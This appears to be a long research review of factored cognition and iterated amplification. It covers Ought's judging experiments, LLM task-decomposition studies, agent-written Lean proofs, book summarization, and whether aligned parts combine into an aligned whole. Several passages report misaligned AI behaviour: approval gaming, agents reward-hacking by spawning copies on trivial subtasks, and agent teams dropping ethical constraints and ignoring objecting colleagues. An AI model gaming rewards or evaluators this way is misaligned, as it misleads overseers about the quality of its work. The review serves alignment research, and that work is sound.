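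Relay programming divided the work over time. One programmer worked on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, and the next had to continue from the code and notes left behind. Some pieces were easy to hand over. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a participant could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. But each new programmer had to spend part of the turn reading, and longer notes left less time for work. The results were disappointing, and a critic of factored cognition later cited them as evidence against it.

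### Honest and malicious experts

After Ought switched to factored evaluation in March 2019, it tested whether a judge can supervise experts who know more than the judge does. A typical question was what a critic on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. Ought set the following rules:

- Two experts read the whole review and propose different answers. One is honest, and the other tries to get the judge to accept a wrong answer.
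- The judge can read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words, which is much less than the review.
- The judge can ask up to six questions before choosing an answer.
- The experts can quote the review, and neither can lie about a quotation or where it appears.

Each question the judge asked started another game. Both experts answered the question, and a different judge had to decide which answer was honest, asking further questions if necessary. At the bottom of this tree of questions, a judge had to choose without asking any.

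Ought hoped that participants would discover good strategies by trying to win. They mostly found tactics specific to these rules and album reviews. A more general strategy was to split each answer into separate claims and ask the experts for evidence on each. Another was to ask the experts how likely each answer was to be better and which parts were likely to mislead. Ought thought both strategies were promising but neither was sufficient.

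Judges also misread questions or picked the wrong answer by accident, so the malicious expert could win without outwitting them. The process was also slow: one tree ran for more than two months without finishing, with 22 participants working on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these questions.

In a separate project, Ought tested whether a model could learn to break questions into parts, as H′ does in imitative amplification. It trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human examples. A person might estimate how many cells a small frog has, for instance, by finding the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then dividing the first by the second. On estimation questions held back from training, the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. Another system broke factual questions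 into parts, looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. These figures reflect GPT-2's abilities more than how well questions can be broken into parts.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought published its most detailed experiment in January 2020. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and supported each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

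Each judge saw only part of the argument and could not read the review itself. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. In ordinary debate, by contrast, the judge usually sees the whole exchange.

Ought analyzed arguments about 49 reviews, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments on three versions of each argument: the claim alone (depth 0), the claim with quotations (depth 1), and the claim with subclaims and quotations (depth 2). At depth 2, the average argument had 4.2 steps, and between seven and eight people judged each step.

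The verdict depended on these judgments, a percentile and a threshold. The percentile determined how much weight the most skeptical judges had. If four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. That is below a threshold of 23%, so the step fails, and so does the whole claim.

Ought chose both numbers after seeing the data, separately for each depth. It aimed to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The first two rows below include two extra reviews.

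| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The 69% is less impressive than it looks. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, and fitting the two numbers raised accuracy to 55% even for judges without evidence. With only 49 arguments, the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points. Ought said the results don't show whether depth 2 is better than depth 1.

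The result also depended heavily on the settings. At three other settings for depth 2, accuracy was 67%, 59% and 55%. The best settings used a value close to the lowest judgment on each step, so one skeptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. This probably helped because most judges were too trusting. They gave most steps more than a 50% chance of being true, including steps that the experts had written to be false.

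The experiment shows that people with very little context can reject some bad arguments. At the best setting, they rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also more than half of the true ones.

### Why the judges were wrong

To study the mistakes, Ought used a more lenient rule, under which nine false claims passed. In eight of these, the judges had missed that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's *political statement* reach the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims showed that the excitement was about its political statement.

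The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals could contain only quotations and a quotation can't show that something is missing. In another case, the claim was that a film's activists were in high school. In the supporting quotations, the critic called them "kids" and "brats", but as an insult to immature adults. Details scattered through the review made this clear, including that one activist had graduated from college, but a short quotation couldn't convey them all. Allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words might have fixed both cases, though Ought had not tested that.

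The same rule rejected twelve true claims. Mistakes by the experts contributed substantially to eight of these rejections. The experts had sometimes chosen a debatable claim or supported a good claim with an overly specific subclaim.

For six of the twelve claims, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous, a problem that better experts might not have been able to fix. One review, for example, described a character's small humiliations at length. It is clear from the whole passage, but not from any single sentence, that the reviewer liked the film. Larger trees might help, as Ought expected, but the example resembles Zhu's point about translation, where the meaning comes from reading the passage as a whole.

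### Why did the experiments end?

Ought hoped to show that deeper trees are more accurate, and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. It doesn't seem to have published any further experiments of this kind. Evans (2020) announced the film review results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later asked there what had happened to the program and what that implied for factored cognition, but nobody answered on the page.

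The experiments were inconclusive when they ended. According to its later posts, Ought next raised $3.8 million, took up forecasting, and then built Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarizes academic papers. Ought did not explain the change in those posts. The change is weak evidence that the experiments had failed, because Ought may have found a more useful project.

### Dividing questions among language models

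Ought returned to dividing up production in 2023, with language models as the workers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a human developer writes a program that divides a task into several model calls. The developer runs the program on examples with known answers, finds the step that fails, improves or further divides that step, and repeats.

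They tried this on questions about scientific papers, and each call usually included one paragraph or a selection of paragraphs. Accuracy on new papers rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% for reporting how well participants kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about language-processing research. The placebo result comes from only 20 test cases.

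For the placebo task, the developers first had the model follow their own reasoning for deciding whether a trial used a placebo. It listed the groups in the trial, described each one, and asked whether any received a placebo. They also tried asking the same question about every paragraph and combining the answers. Together, the two methods raised accuracy from 71% to 98%, but almost all of the gain came from the paragraph-by-paragraph method. A simple search for words such as "placebo" scored 94%.

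Dividing the task therefore helped a 2022 model mainly to find the right passage in a long paper. Putting as much of the paper as possible into one prompt gave only 69%. The benefit of division should shrink as models get better at reading long documents. Even with the 2022 model, more steps didn't always help. When the developers added a step that reviewed the selected paragraphs together, accuracy on the treatment question fell from 61% to 54%.

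Models can also fail when they combine answers. Reppert and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model got the main question wrong about 40% of the time even when it had answered every subquestion correctly.

Researchers at Anthropic, led by Ansh Radhakrishnan, studied a possible safety benefit in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). A model's stated reasoning is faithful if the model really uses it to reach its answer. They compared three methods:

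- In **chain of thought**, the model reasons step by step.
- In **chain-of-thought decomposition**, the model writes subquestions and answers them in the same context.
- In **factored decomposition**, separate copies of the model answer the subquestions, each in its own context.

Factored decomposition produced the most faithful reasoning but the lowest accuracy, and chain-of-thought decomposition fell in between on both measures. This trade-off is plausible because a copy of the model that can't see the main question can't reason toward a conclusion chosen in advance, but it may also lack a fact it needs. The researchers tested only one model on four sets of questions, and they hoped training could reduce the loss of accuracy.

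### A million steps without an error

Extreme division has succeeded most clearly on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. When the leading models of 2025 had to write out the whole solution, they did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

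Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system worked like this:

1. At least three calls answer the same step.
2. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
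3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next step.

The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. If each answer is right with probability p, wrong answers all agree, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, then the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

If p is 99%, the first error without voting would come after about 100 moves on average. With a lead of three votes, the chance of a perfect million-move solution is 34%, and with a lead of four it is 99%. The chance rises so much because the extra vote divides the error rate per step by 99.

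This result is encouraging for production trees because voting stops errors from accumulating, with little extra computation, if the errors are independent and the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Discarding suspicious answers helped make the errors more independent. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for short ones, and several long answers to the same question tended to be wrong together. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

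The experiment tested only whether models can carry out a plan. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. A programmer could solve the puzzle with a few lines of code. In a preliminary test, the researchers had models work out for themselves how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, and called the results promising. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide in this way.

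### When one step is too hard

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle with harder steps. Two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers again supplied the strategy and used a separate call for each move. With voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts when n was 11 but never when n was 13, which takes only 195 moves.

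The model was almost always right on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes those errors more likely. If the right move gets 40% of the votes on average and a single wrong move gets the rest, the right move wins only 23% of the time when the winner needs a three-vote lead, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a ten-vote lead. Because each call receives only the current position, no later call can detect and undo the mistake.

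Their remedy gives each worker more to do when the calls disagree. The model plans eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the system tallies the current move that each plan implies. Planning ahead can expose a bad move, because the moves after it stop making sense. With this change, o4-mini solved the 13-piece version in 76% of attempts.

One-move steps also held back a stronger model. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make any number of moves before handing over to a fresh copy. It often got a hard move right if it had just made some easy ones. The harness that Zhao and colleagues studied likewise began to hurt performance once the model inside it had improved.

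Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggle with different moves, so a mixed team might do better. This is a problem for iterated amplification because it uses copies of one model, M. The copies will tend to fail at the same steps, and asking more copies won't help.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The largest examples of divided work are two mathematical proofs from 2026. Both are formal proofs, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Formal proofs take much longer to write than proofs for human readers, who can fill in obvious steps themselves.

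According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and mathematicians expected a formal version of the proof to take years. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude, the AI model developed by Anthropic, wrote one in 11 days. It contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work succeeded after the researchers switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. The platform keeps a shared map of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent can post a new statement, prove an existing one, or search plain-language descriptions for a result it can reuse.

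In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. They also corrected each other. On the third day, one agent noticed that another's planned proof rested on a false claim, and the second agent dropped the plan. On the fourth day, an agent found that a step another agent had expected to take days depended on a theorem that was expected to take months.

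People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities. But the agents had a published human proof to follow, so mathematicians had already divided the problem at the highest level. The agents then divided that proof into thousands of statements small enough to prove. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the theorem, thinks people can learn a great deal about formalization from the result but nothing new about mathematics.

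In October, the company Axiom Math completed a larger project, a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. These are the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof of the classification runs to about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

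People did more of the planning in advance for *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues). The blueprint they first gave the agents draws on 139 papers and books. The project also exposed a problem in a published argument for one of the main theorems, which the formal proof avoids by using a different argument.

These agents worked differently from a tree of 15-minute workers. In the Fermat project, they wrote about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. They could also consult the whole shared library, so the team was closer to strong HCH with an external memory than to weak HCH.

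### What a proof checker changes

If nobody could check the 29,500 theorems and each had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a trillion. Lean removes this problem because it rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing. Dividing the work badly can waste time, but it can't produce a false theorem, and agents can keep trying until something works.

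Lean can't verify that a statement means what its author intended. This is easy to check for Fermat's theorem, because the statement involves only whole numbers and powers. A separate program also confirmed that the statement matched the version in Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics. The classification is harder to check because its statement refers to several families of groups and 26 exceptions, all of which need correct formal definitions.

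The two projects are therefore strong evidence that models can divide the production of a very large proof, but almost no evidence about factored evaluation, because Lean checked the proofs. Software can also be checked automatically, but less completely. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It can build the Linux operating system, which is an impressive test, but a compiler that passes this test could still contain mistakes that a proof checker would have ruled out.

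| Experiment | Work divided | What each worker saw | What caught mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Album reviews (Ought) | Evaluation | Up to 650 characters | Further questions and reliable quotations |
| Film reviews (Ought) | Evaluation | One step of an argument | Several judges on each step |
| Scientific papers (Reppert and colleagues) | Production | Usually one or more paragraphs | A developer who knew the answers |
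| Towers of Hanoi (Meyerson and colleagues) | Production | The strategy, position and last move | Voting |
| Checkers Jumping (Pushkin and Abbé) | Production | The strategy and position, with some plans of eight moves | Voting and planning ahead |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Production | A shared library of theorems | Other agents and Lean |

### Wentworth's objection

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against relying on problem factorization, or dividing a problem among many people. He accepted that some problems divide well, citing assembly lines and competitive markets. He also accepted that 100 people can do whatever one person can do in a month, because one of them can do it all. But factored cognition requires the group to succeed when each member does only a small task. A plan for aligning AI that relied on this approach would also have to divide every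 subproblem that arises, so a single one that people can't divide could make the plan fail.

Much of his evidence came from existing organizations, which seem to work worse as they grow. Like Saunders and Hubinger, he worried that persuasive nonsense would spread through HCH. For example, someone deep in the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and well-meaning people might keep passing the message up.

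Wei Dai replied that economists attribute most of organizations' inefficiency to their members' conflicting interests, and that copies of one person don't have this problem. HCH also has unlimited free labor. Wentworth answered that he had seen coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing. He thought the harder problem was information, such as working out which contributions had helped.

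The Fermat project supports Wentworth on this point. Its agents were copies of one model with a common goal, but the early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the work. With a shared map of theorems and better software, the team could do an enormous amount of work. Coordination problems can therefore arise without conflicting interests, but they don't have to get worse as the team grows.

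Another commenter had expected the disappointing relay results and still thought that a small team of copies would do much better than one person. That seems reasonable. People who get ten minutes each on a problem are a poor model of a team that can ask questions and share a memory, so the relay experiment is weak evidence against better-organized teams.

The worry about persuasive nonsense fits the film review experiment, where judges accepted arguments with missing evidence. Persuasive nonsense didn't stop the proof projects, because a persuasive message can't make Lean accept a false theorem. One commenter had suggested that HCH might be less vulnerable if its members could test many of their answers by experiment, and Lean provides such a test for every theorem. A related suggestion was that most of the tree could work on supervising the rest. Wentworth replied that designing such supervision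 looked about as hard as alignment itself.

Checkers Jumping is a small example of his point that one bad subproblem can be enough. The difficulty may lie in how the researchers divided the task, since the same model could get past the hard moves when it could look ahead.

Wentworth had also said that he was much more optimistic about dividing mathematics than about dividing anything that involves the real world. The proof projects are what he would have expected, so they do little to answer his objection. A better test would be a problem such as choosing a transit system, where the team has no published solution to follow and no program can check its work.

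## Do findings about one variant hold for the others?

In 2019, Rohin Shah sorted the recursive proposals into two groups. He classed HCH, factored cognition and the usual, imitative form of iterated amplification as task-based, meaning that the AI learns to perform a task or to reason in a particular way. He classed factored evaluation and recursive reward modeling as reward-based, meaning that the AI learns to provide a reward that gives some other system good incentives. By his definition, approval-based amplification is also reward-based, because the team's work goes into scoring M's answers.

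Shah found task-based schemes more elegant when everything works. He expected reward-based schemes to hold up better when training is imperfect, for the reason the block-stacking robot illustrates.

The two groups need different evidence. An experiment showing that people can answer hard questions by dividing them would support a task-based scheme if the answers are good enough to copy and M can copy them. A reward-based scheme requires the team to rank answers correctly, including any strange ones M produces, and M must produce good answers often enough to learn from them. Applying a result from one group to the other therefore requires an extra assumption, and some of these assumptions are much safer than others.

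### From producing answers to judging them

The full factored cognition hypothesis implies factored evaluation, because a tree of people that can answer every question can also answer "How good is answer X to question Q?" But no experiment has shown that a tree can answer every question. Experiments show that a team can divide one kind of task, such as finding the placebo in a medical trial, and judging answers may be a different kind of task.

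Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same method on several kinds of question. They picked the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. The model divided each question into subtasks, answered them, and flagged subtasks for a person when its confidence was below 80%. It then combined all the answers. Accuracy was higher than that of people working without help by 10 percentage points on factual search questions, 25 on questions about long texts, and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but it was no higher on three sets of questions about detecting deception.

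Detecting deception means judging how somebody behaves, but Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and left out whether the AI was acting deceptively. Shi and colleagues later said of this result that the purpose of the evaluation was lost when the model divided the task. This result comes from only about 30 questions, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. Even so, a researcher who had tested only the first three kinds of question would have been too optimistic about the fourth.

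### From judging answers to producing them

A team that can judge answers can also produce them by checking candidates until one passes. How well this works depends on how rare good answers are. Suppose the team approves every good answer and wrongly approves one in every 1,000 bad answers.

| Share of candidates that are good | Candidates needed before one passes, on average | Chance that the one that passes is good |
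|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 990 | 1% |

The judges are equally accurate in every row, but on the hardest questions nearly every answer they approve is wrong because they see so many bad answers for each good one. A finding that people judge answers well therefore supports a claim about producing good answers only if the judges' error rate is much lower than the share of good candidates. A proof checker easily meets this condition. Ought's judges, who accepted one false claim in 25 at their best setting, would meet it only on questions where good answers are already common.

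### From honest mistakes to answers selected to pass

During training, approval gaming raises the rate at which bad answers pass. The table assumes that this rate is fixed, and a test on honest mistakes doesn't measure the increase. Even if judges catch 95% of the errors that people make while trying to be right, M can learn to make only the kinds that the judges miss.

Ought's experiments were a better test, because people deliberately argued for false claims. But a training run generates far more misleading arguments than the handful a person writes.

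Help from a model may not close the gap. In a second test, Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy on the hard questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions where the model's suggestions were right, where accuracy rose 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that people got better at catching the model's errors.

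Optimization can also spoil the division into subtasks. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that can hand subtasks to copies of itself. They compared two bonuses for delegating:

- 0.4 times the share of copies that succeed
- 0.4 times the number of copies that succeed

An agent that solves its task alone earns 1 under either rule. An agent that fails but launches ten copies on trivial subtasks earns 0.4 under the first rule and 4 under the second. Under the second rule, the agents launched more and more copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and their success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps. The people in Ought's experiments had no reason to divide questions this way, so those experiments couldn't have revealed the problem.

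The training method in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* requires an agent to write the criteria for success before a copy of itself starts work on a delegated subtask, so the agent can't fit them to the result. The method gives no task reward for writing criteria. The same model also solves the subtasks, so if writing criteria earned that reward, the scores could rise together without any real improvement.

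### From people to trained models

M may not keep the structure of the tree it learned from. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to split a mathematics problem into subproblems, solve those in order, and then solve the original. They had to require at least three subproblems, because without this rule the model gradually stopped proposing useful ones and went back to solving each problem directly.

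In iterated amplification, distillation is supposed to let M answer without the tree of subquestions, but some of the hoped-for safety benefits come from that tree. Radhakrishnan et al. found that reasoning was most faithful when separate copies of a model answered the subquestions. That finding doesn't apply to a distilled M that answers in one step, because it uses no separate copies.

Tests can also underestimate how well divided work performs when the models have not been trained for it. The table shows the average share of competition problems that two models in Liang and colleagues' study solved per attempt.

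| Model | Style | Before training | After training in that style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step by step | 5.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divided | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Step by step | 42.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Divided | 40.2% | 46.1% |

Dividing the problem made both models worse before training, but it was the better method for both after training. The size of the advantage is uncertain because ordinary training harmed Qwen3-4B. When the researchers trained that model only on the hardest problems and let it write longer answers, the divided version led by 51.3% to 49.9%.

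A trained model can also keep using a tree of copies when a task needs one. Gandhi and colleagues trained agents on medium-difficulty problems in a game where players craft items from other items, then tested them on hard problems. When the agents could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, those that could delegate solved 88% of the hard problems and those working alone solved none. When they could read the whole problem at once, those that could delegate still solved 88%, and those working alone solved 20%. The agents used deeper trees for harder items, and a single layer of copies for reading long transcripts. But the subtasks were mostly smaller versions of the original task, and Gandhi and colleagues note that real work often needs different kinds of subtasks, such as searching, debugging and checking.

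### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Decomposition helps some tasks more than others, even when a program can check the result, such as a crafted item, a competition answer or a formal proof. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha, 2026) splits the reward for an agent's work among a fixed list of subtasks. Performance rose by 11.5 points in ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, and by 9.8 points in FrozenLake, a navigation game. On two sets of research and question-answering tasks, any gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The method helped most where performance varied a lot between subtasks.

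Tasks without a clear score add another difficulty, because some of their subtasks may be just as hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether an AI is scheming (secretly working against its developers). One subtask might be to judge how relevant an experiment is to that question. No program can settle this, and a person's mistake could invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Dividing the task is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

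The pieces of evidence may also share a flaw. If four experiments each have an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all four mislead is one in 10,000. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as one in ten. Workers who each judge only one experiment would have no way to notice that the experiments share an assumption.

### Summarizing novels with two training targets

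The closest thing to a direct comparison of the variants came from a team at OpenAI that Christiano and Leike managed. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, using one way of dividing the task and two ways of training. A fixed program did the dividing:

1. It cut a book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each, and M summarized every passage.
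2. It joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and M summarized the result.
3. It kept joining summaries in this way until one covered the whole book, usually after three rounds.

Hired labelers wrote example summaries for imitation. For reinforcement learning, they compared pairs of M's summaries, and their choices were used to train a reward model. Above the lowest level, the labelers read M's summaries instead of the book, so M was helping H, as in iterated amplification. This saved a lot of work, because a labeler needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as a single subtask.

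To test the models, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which M had not seen. Two labelers read each book in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Reinforcement learning did significantly better than imitation for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, but the difference was smaller for a model with 6 billion. The imitation model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir abruptly introduces a woman called Laura who has cancer, while the reinforcement learning model's best summary covers the main events of his presidency. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, but its summaries were on average much worse than the ones people wrote.

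The reinforcement learning models had trained on far more data, so this was not a fair test of the targets. The researchers ran a second test with the smaller model, using about the same number of labels for each method. A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes and a comparison about 1.8 minutes, which gives the hours below.

| Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Better summaries |
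|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations (1,080 hours) | 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons (690 hours) | About equal |
| 20,000 demonstrations (2,170 hours) | 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons (1,380 hours) | Reinforcement learning |

This fits what Saunders expected in 2019. He thought M could learn faster from imitation at first, because good human examples reduce the need to explore, and faster from reinforcement learning where the examples are hard for it to reproduce.

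However, the second comparison covered only the lowest level of the tree, where labelers read the original passage instead of relying on M's summaries of it, so it mostly compared targets without amplification. It is good evidence that labelers' comparisons are a more efficient way to improve short summaries once M is fairly good. It doesn't show whether the advantage grows or shrinks at higher levels, where H relies on M.

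The experiment is more informative about transfer between levels. Models trained by reinforcement learning only to summarize a book's opening passages and combine those summaries into one did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. Extra training on passages also tended to improve the summaries one level up. But summaries of whole books got lower ratings than those from any of the individual subtasks, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

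Some of the problems came from dividing the text and would affect either training target. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. M was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Labelers rating higher-level summaries couldn't correct such errors, because their instructions were to judge each summary against the text M had received. M could therefore earn a high rating for accurately summarizing a lower-level summary that was wrong.

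Other problems depended on the training target. Reinforcement learning made M's writing less varied, and at one point M tended strongly to begin summaries by saying that some character "reflects". The researchers responded by starting each new round of reinforcement learning from the latest imitator. A study of imitation alone would probably have missed the "reflects" habit, though it would have found the mistake about the proposal.

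### What later experiments vary

Later experiments mostly change something other than the training target, or change several things at once. Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning throughout and varied whether the model divided the problem. Gandhi and colleagues kept reinforcement learning and delegation and varied the reward. Their agents solved 89% of the crafting problems when each copy earned a reward for its own subtask, and 79% when every copy received the top agent's reward. This is useful evidence about how to assign credit within a tree, but both versions train on reward.

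*SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a task-based system that learns to delegate web research by imitating recorded runs. Some runs deliberately include unreliable helpers, so that the main agent has to divide the work more carefully and check the results. In *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), one model divides tasks on websites and another carries them out. Both train by imitation before starting reinforcement learning, the same order that Wu and colleagues used. Any improvement in the second stage could come from the new target or from more training.

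A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on H's answers and another on H's ratings, with the same task decomposition, helpers and amount of human time. The comparison would be at a level of the tree where H can't do the task without M.

### Do good parts make a good whole?

All the variants that divide a task have to combine the subtask solutions into a complete one. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* uses the term "part-to-complete generalization" for the hypothesis that if the subtask solutions are aligned with human values, the complete solution will be too.

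The proposal that depends on it replaces the human who divides questions with a powerful planner. The planner splits a task into subtasks, and a human-level AI, regularly updated to match people's current values, solves each one and scores how well the solution fits those values. The planner then assembles the complete solution, and a program checks that it works. The planner's reward is the result of this check plus the sum of the scores for the parts. Nobody scores how well the complete solution fits people's values, because the proposal is meant for solutions too complex for a human-level judge.

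The paper's example is an agent booking a restaurant that suits every guest. It has three harmless subtasks: ask a guest which restaurants they like, find one that everybody likes, and book a table. In the right order, these lead to one booking. But the agent could book every restaurant that anyone mentions and look for the overlap afterwards. If six guests each name three different places, it makes 18 bookings.

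The paper suggests limiting how the planner can combine the parts. In this case, a ban on placing one loop inside another would have prevented the extra bookings. The paper also suggests asking the judge to assess a summary of the whole plan and avoiding very simple subtasks, which push more of the logic into the combination. The reward may also need changing because it adds up the scores for the parts, so a planner could earn more by inventing easy subtasks, as Gandhi and colleagues' agents did when they earned a bonus for each success.

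Wu and colleagues' results are an early warning about quality, since good summaries of a book's parts led to worse summaries of the whole book. The closest test of values is a more recent paper, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which single agents and teams of agents based on the same model did the same jobs. In ten jobs, the agents wrote business proposals for situations based on real cases of alleged corporate misconduct. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles and to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

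Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. The researchers measured ethics mostly against Anthropic's published principles for the model. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated scores.

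The transcripts suggest how agents that behaved well individually produced bad results as a team. Managers divided the work, and any constraint they didn't write into a subtask tended to disappear. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents making financial projections or searching the web just did their part. Colleagues ignored the agents who objected and then stopped emailing them. On the news task, single agents usually added safeguards against misinformation, but teams almost never did.

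With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed on the proposals (from 0.48 to 0.05) and the hospital task (from 0.15 to 0.01), but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Whether good parts produce a good whole therefore seems to depend on both the model and the task.

Shen and colleagues didn't train agents on rewards for subtasks, so they didn't test whether a planner would learn the intention behind such rewards. Their result is still a problem for imitation, because an M that copied these teams would copy proposals that had already lost the ethics. Approval gives H another chance to catch this by asking whether the complete proposal is ethical. That helps only if H remembers to ask and the team can answer without losing the point of the question, as happened with deception.

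### Which variants does each result support?

| Kind of result | Variants it supports | Missing assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A team divides one kind of task and produces good answers | Imitative amplification, for that kind of task | For the reward-based variants: the team can also judge answers it didn't write |
| People judge honest answers by dividing the work | Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling, early in training | They also catch answers that training has selected to pass |
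| People see through experts who try to mislead them | Approval-based amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate | Training won't find tricks that the experts missed |
| People can judge answers but can't produce them | The reward-based variants | For imitation: a search will find good answers before it finds the judges' mistakes |
| Reinforcement learning teaches M to divide tasks that a program can check | The reward-based variants, where a program can replace H | H's judgments are as hard to exploit as the program's |
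| Many agents write a formal proof | Imitative amplification, in mathematics | Other tasks have an equally strict check |
| Comparisons improve short summaries more cheaply than demonstrations | The reward-based variants, where H needs little help | The advantage remains when H relies on M |
| Every part of a solution is acceptable | None by itself | The parts combine into an acceptable whole |
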